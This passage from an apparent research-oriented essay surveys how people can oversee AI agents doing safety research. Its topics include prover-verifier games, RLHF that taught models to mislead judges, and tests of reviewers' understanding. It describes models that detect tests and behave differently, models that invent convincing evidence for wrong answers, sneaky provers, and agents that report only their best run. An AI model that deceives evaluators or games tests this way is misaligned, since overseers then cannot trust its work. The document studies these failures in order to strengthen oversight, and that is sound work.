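The April researchers could follow the agents' methods. One method estimates how often the weak teacher is wrong on different kinds of question and combines this with the student's own guesses to correct the teacher's answers. It then trains the student on the corrected answers. Wen and colleagues spent much less time understanding such methods than they would have spent inventing them, though Anthropic warns that future methods may be harder to follow.

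They could also explain one failure of the second-best method, which relied heavily on the student's guesses before training. Those guesses were much worse in coding than in mathematics. This explanation is useful because it predicts that the method will fail wherever the guesses are poor. They suspect that something similar went wrong in the production trial, but they tried only one simple way of obtaining the model's guesses, so this suspicion is still untested.

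The August study shows more about which methods agents choose than about why those methods succeed. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% trained it to prefer better answers over worse ones. The methods grew more complicated over time, but among methods from the same stage of the search, the complicated ones did no better than the simpler ones. An experiment that restricted either the training goal or the data suggested that the goal mattered more.

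The mini-papers don't fill this gap. They record why an agent expected a method to work, and a high score does not show that it worked for that reason. Suppose an agent changes the training data, the training goal and the order of the examples, and the honesty score rises by 20 points. One of the changes may have caused the whole rise, and the model may have become more honest or just better at recognising questions about honesty.

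A requirement can cover more than the score. The agent should remove each part of the method in turn and report what happens, as many of the April agents did on their own. It should also use its explanation of why the method works to name a case where the method should fail, and then test that case. If the method works there too, it is better than expected, but the explanation is probably wrong.

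### When a result replicates and still misleads

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a test file whose name reveals its purpose. Suppose the file is called scheming_test.py, the name is visible to the model being tested, and the model schemes in none of 500 trials. A second laboratory reruns the package, including the file name, and also gets zero. It then writes 500 new situations, puts them in the same file and gets zero again. Everyone becomes more confident, but all three results show only how the model behaves when the file name reveals the test.

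A reimplementation might expose the problem by luck, for example if the second team named its file task_17.py and found that the model schemed in 60 of 500 trials. Once someone suspects the file name, the team can easily test it by running the same trials under both names and comparing the results. If the results are the same, the team has ruled out only the file name. The model could still recognise the test from its wording or from an unrealistic situation.

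The same difficulty affects any benchmark, because repeating an experiment does not show that its measure is a good proxy. Other researchers could reproduce the 0.97 in the April study and still learn little about supervising a very capable AI. The teacher in that study was a tiny model, whose mistakes may be quite unlike those of people. The researchers also needed the correct answers to calculate the score, and nobody will have those when AI systems do work that people cannot judge.

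The first version of *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen et al., 2026) stated that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works", although fallible people chose the benchmarks. The current version replaces this with a more modest statement about evaluations specified in advance and drops "reliably" from the title.

Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to grow when agents begin to design the measures as well as optimise them, because a flaw in one measure then affects all the research that relies on it. For each benchmark, a person should have to state what property it stands for and how a model could score well without it. In the honesty test, one way is for the model to be evasive. The agent should then test for evasiveness separately, with a measure that nobody has used to choose the method.

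### Automation collapse

It would save a great deal of work if agents could invent safety methods in any way they liked, while people only tested the resulting models and kept those that passed. An argument known as *automation collapse* holds that people would still have to do the main work of showing that a model is safe:

1. Agents search for a training method, and experiments designed by people decide which model to accept.
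2. Passing those experiments is evidence of safety only if an unsafe model would probably have failed them.
3. To judge whether it would have failed, people have to understand what kinds of model the search could produce and how such a model might pass for the wrong reason.
4. The agents, the search and the experiments therefore amount to one large training procedure that people have designed, and it needs the same case for its safety as any other.

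The automated scheme has then "collapsed" into a human-written one. It could still be useful because it could produce results much faster. But people should write the case for its safety before they start, and ask whether they could get the same result with less automation. For example, an agent that is free to choose its methods might design elaborate traps to reveal bad behaviour. If people understand why the traps would work, they may be able to replace the agent with something easier to analyse, such as a single attacker model that rewrites conversations to provoke bad behaviour.

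People can avoid the collapse by also judging the agents' reasoning and any new kinds of experiment the agents invent. But then people are doing hard-to-supervise tasks and no longer relying on experiments alone.

A good medical trial can show that a drug is effective without explaining how it works, and doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew its mechanism. Relying on a trial still requires an argument that future patients will respond much as the patients in the trial did. That argument is usually short and convincing because being in a trial doesn't change how a drug acts. It is harder to make for a model, which can sometimes detect that it is being tested and may also face situations in use that no test included.

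Even without these problems, passing a test suite doesn't rule out rare failures. A model that passes 1,000 tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures a day if it performs a million tasks a day.

The August study is a good test of the argument because it involves two kinds of claim. The first is that a method improves the score on a benchmark the agents never saw. This needs only a short argument, mainly that the agents had no access to the hidden questions and that the improvement was too large to be luck. Automation saved people a lot of work on this claim. The second would be that a model trained this way is safe to use. Someone would have to argue that the benchmarks cover the failures that matter and that good behaviour on them will continue in use, and the experiments cannot supply that argument. Chen and colleagues accept that their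 evaluations are only proxies for how a model will behave in use.

Automation can also make the argument harder to write. Suppose the experiments pass 1% of methods that don't work. If people devise one method and it passes, they have fairly good evidence for it. If agents try 1,600 methods and none of them works, about 16 will still pass, and the agents will present the best of these. The argument has to account for the size of the search and for agents that look for weaknesses in the experiments.

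Automation collapse is right about claims that a model is safe, but matters much less for narrow claims about measured performance. An organisation can let agents search freely for methods that improve a score, provided it reports the result as an improvement in that score. Before anyone uses the result to justify a release, a named person should write down why an unsafe model would have failed the tests. That person should then revise the argument whenever agents find a shortcut nobody predicted.

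## Training models to write work that is easy to check

Rules about arguments, proofs and experiments specify what an agent must hand over, but a developer can also train the agent to write work that people can check more easily. The simplest way would be to reward the agent whenever readers approve of its work, but readers sometimes approve of work that is wrong, and the training would then reward the agent for misleading them.

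### Training on human approval

Many developers already do something like this through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model called the *reward model* learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the first model to get high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how this training affects the people who judge the answers.

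In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Judges had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked and could run tests on it. For the story questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one built for the task and one built from general ratings of chatbots. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because the students mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

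| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' actual accuracy. When the trained models argued for wrong answers, they contradicted themselves less often and invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote. The judges spent at least as long on the trained models' answers as on the earlier ones, so carelessness does not explain the judges' errors.

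Later work casts doubt on how much of this was due to RLHF. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, ICLR Blogposts) found that the training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the stories at all. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model learned to give the same letter, A or B, to almost every question. They then supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy.

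The critique *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* repaired only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with human judges. When it kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text may not explain all of the original result. In a reply printed in the forum version of the critique, Wen and colleagues defended the design, writing that truncation is common in training and that withholding the story imitated a judge with no time to read a long source.

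The 2024 percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, though Chandna and colleagues agree that the danger is real. Their repair also suggests that the danger is greatest when the evaluator lacks the information to check an answer. Being right was a good way to earn the reward when the reward model had the full story, but otherwise the reward model could only judge how an argument sounded. People reviewing a hard-to-supervise task often have much the same problem. Consistent with this, Wen and colleagues found that models they trained on true correctness misled judges far less often.

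Training that improves accuracy may not make errors easier to find. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, followed two small open models through several stages of training. Accuracy on school mathematics rose by as much as 56 percentage points, but raters became no better overall at using the models' explanations to tell right answers from wrong ones. Raters who saw only the answers accepted some of the wrong ones. When raters also saw one model's explanations, they caught 72% of these errors before a stage of preference training and 60% after it.

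The raters in that comparison were other AI models, which Zhu and colleagues had checked against 19 students. The students correctly judged 83.6% of answers to competition problems when they saw the answer alone and 80.9% when they also saw an explanation. The drop could be due to chance, but the explanations gave the students little help.

### The prover-verifier game

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried a different kind of training at OpenAI. It rewards a model for convincing a checker only when the model is also right, and it trains the checker against an opponent that tries to fool it. The game has three roles:

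- The *helpful prover* tries to write correct solutions that the checker accepts.
- The *sneaky prover* tries to write incorrect solutions that the checker accepts.
- The *verifier* is the checker, a much smaller model that tries to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

One large model plays both provers, following different instructions for each. It and the verifier both come from the GPT-4 family, but in the main experiment the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power. The small verifier stands in for a person checking the work of a more capable AI. The problems are school mathematics questions with known answers.

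The aim is checkability, which Kirchner and colleagues define by two properties. Let *h*(*x*) be the helpful prover's solution to a problem *x*, and let *v*(*x*, *z*) be the verifier's score for a solution *z*, from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept). Let correct(*x*, *z*) be 1 if the final answer in *z* is right and 0 if wrong.

**Completeness:** for every problem *x*, correct(*x*, *h*(*x*)) = 1 and *v*(*x*, *h*(*x*)) = 1.

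**Soundness:** for every prover *s* of the same type as *h* and every problem *x*, if correct(*x*, *s*(*x*)) = 0, then *v*(*x*, *s*(*x*)) = 0.

Completeness means that the helpful prover is always right and always convinces the verifier, and soundness means that no similar prover can convince the verifier of a wrong answer. A verifier that accepts everything could satisfy completeness, and one that rejects everything would satisfy soundness, so neither property is very useful alone. Real models can only approximate these properties.

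Kirchner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the game leads to both properties. The verifier commits to a way of scoring, and each prover then makes its best response. If the verifier would accept some wrong solution, the sneaky prover would get a higher reward by submitting it, and the verifier would then do better by changing its scoring, so the game is not at a stable point. A helpful prover with a wrong solution could also get a higher reward by switching to a correct one. The game therefore reaches a stable point only when the helpful prover is right and the verifier accepts its solutions and no wrong ones. The proof assumes that a prover can be any function from problems to solutions, which is not true of a language model, and training may not find such a stable point even if one exists.

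In practice, training alternates between the two sides:

1. The verifier trains on a balanced mixture of correct and incorrect solutions and learns to score the correct ones higher.
2. The prover trains on separate problems. For each one, it receives the helpful or the sneaky role at random and earns a reward that depends on its role, the verifier's score and whether its answer is right.
3. The researchers add the new provers' solutions to the verifier's training data and start another round.

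Both models start each round from their original state, so only the verifier's training data changes between rounds. If a trick fools the verifier in one round, the verifier trains on examples of it in the next.

The most successful reward compared the verifier's score for a solution, *V*, with the average score *A* of a batch of solutions to the same problem:

reward = *c* × *r* × (*V* − *A*) if *V* is greater than *A*, and −1 otherwise

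Here *c* is 1 for a correct solution and −1 for an incorrect one, and *r* is 1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. Suppose the verifier gives four solutions scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which average 1.5.

| Verifier's score | Correct? | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | No | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 1 | Yes | −1 | −1 |
| 0 | No | −1 | −1 |

A prover in the helpful role scores lower for a correct but unconvincing solution than for a wrong one that is slightly convincing. A reward that always put correctness first worked worse, though it seems more sensible. The two provers soon wrote in recognisably different styles, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier learned to tell the provers apart by style instead of looking for mistakes.

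OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) shows how the sneaky prover changed. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. An early sneaky solution correctly finds that Shawna is 9 but then claims that 5 × 9 = 36. A later one makes Shawna five times as old as Aliya, so her father is 75 instead of 45. All its arithmetic is correct, so someone who checks only the arithmetic would accept it.

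Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find solutions that fooled the verifier. This result depended on the verifier's size. With a verifier ten times smaller, training was unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues had not tuned the training for every size, so they do not rule out that better settings would have helped.

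### The test with human judges

Kirchner and colleagues then tested whether solutions written for the small verifier were also easier for people to check. They gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected 15,983 judgements after excluding four participants who did no better than chance. Each person saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each model and received no feedback.

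For comparison, the researchers also trained a model only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer, often solved the same problem several ways, and eventually became almost unintelligible. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors when judging these highly optimised solutions as when judging less optimised ones. With the helpful prover, people became faster and more accurate over the rounds of training. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as the original model's, even though the prover solved many more problems.

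This is good evidence that training against a small verifier can help people check solutions, at least in school mathematics. The evidence that people also struggle with the sneaky prover's later work is weaker. It comes from a pilot with ten judges, who always saw solutions from earlier rounds first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results.

### The legibility tax

The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, while the model trained only to be correct solved about 80%. This difference is a *legibility tax*, the performance a model loses when its work has to be checkable as well as correct. OpenAI describes the same result as keeping half of the improvement from training for correctness alone.

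The tax matters even to someone who cares only about avoiding false results, because a less accurate model gives readers more errors to catch. Suppose readers misjudge 30% of hard-to-read solutions and 15% of clear ones, whether the solutions are right or wrong. These error rates are invented, but the ratio is close to the one OpenAI reports. For 1,000 problems:

| Model | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Share of accepted work that is wrong |
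|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, hard to read | 560 | 60 | 9.7% |
| 60% accurate, clear | 510 | 60 | 10.5% |
| 80% accurate, clear | 680 | 30 | 4.2% |

With these numbers, the legibility tax cancels the benefit of clearer writing. Legibility would still help against an agent trying to get one particular false result past its reviewers, because it would halve the agent's chance of success from 30% to 15%. For honest mistakes, a laboratory needs to know both how often the agent is wrong and how often readers notice the errors.

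Kirchner and colleagues think their experiment may overstate the legibility tax. The helpful prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text, so any pressure to write clearly also restricted how it could solve the problem. They suggest letting one model solve the problem without having to write clearly, and training a second to turn its working into something readable.

### Training a translator

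In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) first trained a *solver* only to get the right answer, then left it unchanged. A second model, the *translator*, received each problem with the solver's solution, which it rewrote for a small verifier. A sneaky version of the translator also received the correct answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one.

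They also removed accuracy from the definition of completeness. The verifier must accept the translator's solution whenever its answer is right, but the answer need not always be right. Soundness still requires the verifier to reject every wrong answer. They added a third property, *faithfulness*, which requires the translation to give the same final answer as the solver.

| Model | Correct answers on the test |
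|---|---|
| Untrained solver | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Trained solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the older game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. That is less surprising than it looks, because the translator lost reward whenever it changed the answer. It is less clear whether its solutions were easier to check. Kim and Lee thought the solutions generally became shorter and better organised, but they did not have human readers judge them.

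The 22.3% is also not a fair measure of the 2024 method. Kim and Lee used much smaller models, gave the sneaky prover the correct answers, changed parts of the training and stopped it after four rounds. They acknowledge that their version of the older game might have done better if the prover could reason privately before writing its solution. If so, part of the gain may come from letting a model reason first, which does not require a separate translator.

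One of their examples shows why people need to read the results. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator's solution notes the 42 books, calculates that 3 × 42 = 126, and gives the answer as 168. It has become shorter by leaving out the final step, adding 42 and 126. The sneaky translator's solution has the same two steps but gives 126 as the answer, so a reader can tell which solution is right only by supplying the missing addition.

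### What a faithful translation can hide

Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if it reaches the same conclusion as the solver. In ordinary usage, it would also have to describe how the solver actually got there. Their instructions tell the translator to follow the solver's reasoning, but the reward depends only on the final answer. If the solver guessed, the translator could supply a plausible derivation and still count as perfectly faithful.

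This may not matter for a mathematical solution, because the derivation either works or it doesn't, but it matters more in experimental research. If an agent reported only the best of 40 versions of its honesty test, a translator could explain that version clearly without mentioning the other 39. A laboratory that uses a translator therefore still needs the solver's original working and the experiment logs.

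Even so, one reason to prefer a separate translator is that it does not require training the model's own reasoning to satisfy a checker. Kirchner and colleagues warn that such training can teach a model to hide its intentions.

The translator creates another difficulty when the solver is wrong, as Kim and Lee's was on 43% of the test problems. The translator has to keep the wrong answer, so the formal game rewards it for making that answer convincing. Kim and Lee note in their proof that both translators are then trying to trick the verifier. When they trained the models, they reversed the reward for convincing translations of wrong answers, but an unconvincing translation still lost more points. The penalty for a below-average score was 2 points, while the reversed reward could subtract less than 2 in batches of the size they used. So the translator had no clear incentive to expose the solver's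 mistakes, and the verifier had to catch them.

A better translator would show readers where to look for errors. Zhu and colleagues found that adding new information to explanations reliably helped raters catch errors, but rewriting them in a simpler, more structured or more professional style did not. For mathematics, they had a model compare each solution with several other attempts at the same problem and point out where they conflicted. This improved raters' judgements on every combination of model and mathematics test. The same method did not reliably help with factual questions, where they had to use a stronger model to check each claim. For safety research, a translator could flag results that another agent failed to reproduce, even if it cannot determine which result is right.

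### Harder problems and other ways to help readers

School mathematics is no longer difficult for leading models, so the conflict between accuracy and clarity may not persist on harder work. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, examined 84,396 pieces of written reasoning by 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions. They showed two much weaker models increasingly long portions of each piece and measured how often those models could then finish the problem.

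More accurate models tended to produce reasoning that was less useful to weaker models, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh of 12 for usefulness. But Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the next most accurate, ranked first, so a capable model does not have to be hard to follow. The study had no human readers, and helping a reader finish a problem is different from helping her notice a mistake. The usefulness measure partly predicted how well weak models could verify reasoning in mathematics and logic, but less so for reasoning that depended on facts.

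Presenting a model's work differently may make it easier to check without retraining the model. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people checked a model's reasoning either as ordinary text or in one of three interactive formats. They were most accurate with an interactive graph of the steps, which also helped them locate the exact error. They took an average of 57.9 seconds per question with the graph and 64.7 with the text. This seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' finding that new styles alone do not help, but that study tested rewritten text on AI raters, while these readers were people who could explore the steps. A laboratory could easily try both approaches on its own reviewers.

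A second model can also critique the work for readers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose a solution to a hard programming or logic problem and another say whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged the solution. In three of five combinations of models, the judge did better after hearing from both models than from the proposer alone, by 7 to 16 points on a score that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally. In those three, the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions also fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

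The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections. In the other two combinations, judges tended to rely on the critic's opinion and checked less themselves. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. The pattern is promising, but five combinations are too few to establish a rule. A laboratory can test both conditions before relying on a critic. For example, it could plant errors in 100 reports and see whether the critic finds more of them than the reviewers do alone, and whether the reviewers verify what the critic tells them.

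### Whether the method could work for safety research

All of this training depends on knowing the right answers. Kirchner and colleagues needed the answers to decide which solutions to reward, and Kim and Lee needed them to train the solver and verifier and to tell the sneaky translator which answer to avoid. Nobody has such answers for much of safety research, such as whether a model will stay honest on tasks that last for hours.

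A laboratory could ask experts to supply the missing answers, but then the game would reward agents for convincing the verifier of whatever the experts believe. Suppose the experts wrongly count evasive answers as honest. They would label a report correct if it made the same mistake, so the helpful prover would learn to write such reports clearly and the verifier would learn to accept them. The sneaky prover would never expose the mistake, because it gets no reward for a report that the experts consider right. Further training would make the verifier more confident but would not correct the mistake.

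The method is more promising for parts of safety research that have known answers. Researchers can plant a bug in a grading program, leave a failed run out of a report or attach a number to the wrong experiment. Because they would know which reports were false, they could train agents to write reports in which a small verifier can spot such faults. The sneaky prover could also produce subtle errors for testing human reviewers, who may seem better at catching errors than they are if they are tested only on crude ones.

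It is unknown whether an agent trained this way would also write more checkable arguments about questions without known answers. Kirchner and colleagues hope that training on many kinds of problem would carry over to such questions, but they trained on only one kind. One of Zhu and colleagues' methods did not transfer from mathematics to factual questions, which is a reason for caution.

A laboratory could test whether the training transfers by training agents on three kinds of research question with known answers and testing them on a fourth. Human reviewers would judge equal numbers of correct and subtly false reports from the fourth kind, and the laboratory would report how many false ones they accepted. Success would still leave a gap between the hardest questions with known answers and the questions that decide whether a model is safe. Human reviewers are also less dependable than the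 ideal verifier. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person may misjudge even a prescribed check, and that an honest model may fail to answer a fair question well.

### Checking without understanding

Kirchner and colleagues didn't test whether anyone understood the solutions from their 2024 game, and Kim and Lee didn't test this for their translator. The first study gave people 45 seconds to judge a solution, and the second tested only models. Kirchner and colleagues say that checkability may not capture everything people want from legibility.

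A reader checking the solution to a word problem about Shawna's and Aliya's ages could reject the claim that 5 × 9 = 36 because she knows her times tables, but still be unable to say what would change if Shawna were four times as old as Aliya. Some newer studies, such as *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), ask people to identify the steps an argument depends on as well as find its errors.

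## Testing whether readers understand a result

Asking people whether they understand an agent's research is easy but unreliable, because people often discover how little they understand something only when they have to explain it or use it. A laboratory therefore has to give its readers tasks that require understanding, and make sure they complete them without help from AI.

### Why readers overestimate what they understand

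In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil gave the name *illusion of explanatory depth* to people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand how things work. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their experiments. People rated their understanding of how 48 things work, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. They overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) reports three preregistered studies, with 607 people, that found the illusion again.

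One likely cause is that people confuse knowing how to operate a thing with knowing how it works, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests. A researcher who has run the same lie detector on 50 models could easily make this mistake. People may also feel they know whatever they could quickly look up or learn from an AI. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that the illusion will grow as such answers become easier to get.

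Expertise only partly protects readers from the illusion. Psychologists have found it in experts as well as novices, although Keil (2003) thought most scientists know quite deep causal patterns in their own areas. If he is right, readers are most at risk when an agent's work takes them outside their speciality.

*Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) describes two further illusions that AI could encourage. In the *illusion of exploratory breadth*, scientists believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test. For example, agents might run thousands of honesty tests in short conversations because these are easy to run, and the team might come to believe it has studied honesty in general. In the *illusion of objectivity*, scientists believe that an AI has no standpoint,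 although it reflects those of its developers and training data. A reader could understand one report perfectly and still have both illusions, so tests of a single result will not reveal them.

Messeri and Crockett argue that better models will not solve the problem, because it comes from how people decide what to trust. They did not test this with an experiment, but they cite experiments in which people trusted AI more when a task seemed objective, when it was difficult, and when their workload was high. All three conditions apply to someone reviewing thousands of agents' results.

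There is some direct evidence that people who use AI to solve problems are overconfident. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner et al., 2026) followed students and staff at a German university for six months. On the hardest of four mathematics problems, 47.8% of answers were right, but 82.4% of people believed their answer was right. A smaller share thought they could prove their answer, but that share was still higher than 47.8%. The last round had only 23 participants, and only those who had used ChatGPT rated their confidence, so the percentages may describe slightly different groups.

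It is better for a laboratory to grade readers' explanations of a result than to have readers explain it and then rate their own understanding. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports three studies in which explaining one thing, such as how a zipper works, also lowered people's ratings of their understanding of unrelated things, such as how snow forms. Explaining seems to make people more modest in general, so the drop in a rating does not measure how badly they understood the thing they explained.

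### Four tests

Readers have to take these tests without AI, because a correct answer produced with AI help doesn't show how much the reader understands. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026) describes this problem in university mathematics. Examiners used to treat a correct solution as evidence that the student understood the method, but when an AI may have contributed, they can't tell how much of the solution reflects the student's own competence.

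Telling participants not to use AI does not reliably stop them. In a pilot of the programming experiment in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 35% of the no-AI group used AI anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. The researchers switched to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to confirm compliance.

The invented honesty report, in which a model lied in 3% of graded conversations, can show how each test would work.

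**Explaining the result.** The reader explains from memory how the agent arrived at 3% and why it asked each question both with and without pressure. An examiner compares her answer with a list of essential points written beforehand. A good explanation suggests that she can connect the steps, but she may only be repeating the report's wording. Osano points out that mathematics students routinely learn to state the formal definition of a limit without being able to use it. A follow-up question that the report does not answer, such as what would happen if the model gave random answers, makes it harder to pass by repetition. The test also favours people who speak or write well.

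One test is to have the reader **predict the result of a changed experiment**. The team chooses a change nobody has tried, such as giving the model a mistake of its own to hide. The reader writes down what she expects and why, and then someone runs the experiment. The test is hard to pass by memorising the report. In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) similarly recommends that scientists commit to their predictions or analysis in advance (preregistration) to expose illusions in their own theories.

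One correct prediction is weak evidence that a reader understands a result, because a guess between "higher" and "lower" will be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly five times in a row is only about 3%. Readers may also succeed through general experience with models, so the laboratory should put the same questions to colleagues who have not read the report. If they do just as well, reading it made no measurable difference. A wrong prediction doesn't necessarily show misunderstanding, because someone who fully understands a false theory will make false predictions. The examiner should therefore ask readers both what they expect to happen and what the report implies would happen.

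A laboratory can test a reviewer by planting an error in a copy of the report, such as counting the 200 skipped conversations as honest, and asking her to find it. This test is the closest to a reviewer's daily work, but she can find some errors without understanding the research, for instance by noticing that two totals disagree. She will also search harder than usual if she knows there is an error, so the laboratory should mix altered reports with sound ones. It should also ask her to name the error and explain how it affects the conclusion, so that she doesn't get credit for rejecting a flawed report for a bad reason.

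**Extend the work.** The reader designs a version of the honesty test for tasks that last for hours. The team will need this ability when the next model arrives, and vague understanding is hard to hide in a working design. But this exercise can take days, and she might fail because she lacks time or programming skill, or succeed because of what she already knew. Comparing her design with one she sketched before reading the report gives a better idea of what she learned from it.

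Different readers need different tests. An executive who approves a release, for example, does not need the last one. The laboratory should repeat some of its tests with new questions a month or more later, because someone who passes on the day she reads a report may have forgotten the argument by the time the company uses the model for something new.

### When explanations raise acceptance but not accuracy

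Laboratories can also use planted errors to judge the explanations that agents write. Suppose one group of reviewers receives 40 reports, 20 sound and 20 flawed, and decides which to accept. A comparable group sees the same reports with explanations attached.

| | Sound reports accepted | Flawed reports accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 12 + 12 = 24 of 40 (60%) |
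| With explanations | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 18 + 6 = 24 of 40 (60%) |

The explanations made reviewers accept six more sound reports and six more flawed ones, so reviewers got no better at telling them apart. If the laboratory had tested only sound reports, it would have seen acceptance rise from 60% to 90% and concluded that the explanations worked very well.

Acceptance also became slightly less informative, because 44% of accepted reports were flawed with explanations, compared with 40% without them. Rejection became more informative, because six of the eight rejected reports were flawed, compared with 12 of 20 without explanations. But a laboratory acts on the reports it accepts, and with explanations it accepts 14 flawed ones instead of eight.

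The proportion of sound reports also affects how many decisions are correct. Suppose the same reviewers judge 100 reports, of which 90 are sound, and accept sound and flawed reports at the same rates as before. They make 60 correct decisions without explanations and 84 with them, because most reports are sound and the reviewers now accept more reports of both kinds. But they also accept seven flawed reports instead of four. A laboratory should therefore publish the acceptance rates for sound and flawed reports separately.

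If the explanations had improved judgement, reviewers might have accepted 18 sound reports and only six flawed ones, for an accuracy of 80%. Detecting smaller improvements takes more than 40 decisions, because if the true accuracy were 60%, chance alone could move the measured accuracy by about 15 percentage points either way.

### What people learn when AI does the work

A more capable agent will probably produce better research, but its readers may not learn more from it. *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 118 people. Each person discussed with a model how to solve a problem, then had to carry out a solution alone. This is a version of the extension test, because someone who had agreed with the model's plan without understanding it would have got stuck. People tended to do better after working with models that had higher benchmark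 scores, but the relationship was inconsistent, with clear exceptions. A laboratory that upgrades its agents should therefore test again whether its readers understand the results.

One possible reason is that models are poor judges of what people find hard. The Decoder's *The "curse of knowledge" means smarter AI models don't understand where human learners struggle* reports on a study that asked more than 20 models to estimate how difficult exam questions would be for people. The stronger models did no better than the weaker ones. The study used models such as GPT-5, which are no longer the strongest, but its result is still a reason to let readers decide which parts of a report need more explanation.

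Shen and Tamkin's main experiment measured what people learn about work that an AI helped them produce. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the library's concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

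The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin describe this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The largest gap was in debugging, the skill people most need to supervise AI-written code. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, partly because some spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

How they used the AI seemed to matter a great deal:

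| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
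| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the better programmers may simply have asked better questions. But a laboratory could test the pattern on its own reports. Before taking a test, some readers would have to question the agent, and others would only read what it wrote.

People without AI also ran into more errors, typically three compared with one in the AI group, and had to resolve them alone. Shen and Tamkin think this is partly why the group without AI learned more. A reviewer could get some of the same benefit by doing a small part of the research before reading the agent's version. For the honesty report, she could grade 50 conversations herself before looking at the agent's grading rules. Osano similarly recommends that mathematics students construct before they delegate,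 but leaves open whether this is always necessary or only reflects how people have taught the subject.

This experiment also provides some evidence in favour of self-reports. The AI group reported learning less than the other group, and some of its members said they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. So a laboratory should take a reader's report that she does not understand something more seriously than a report that she does.

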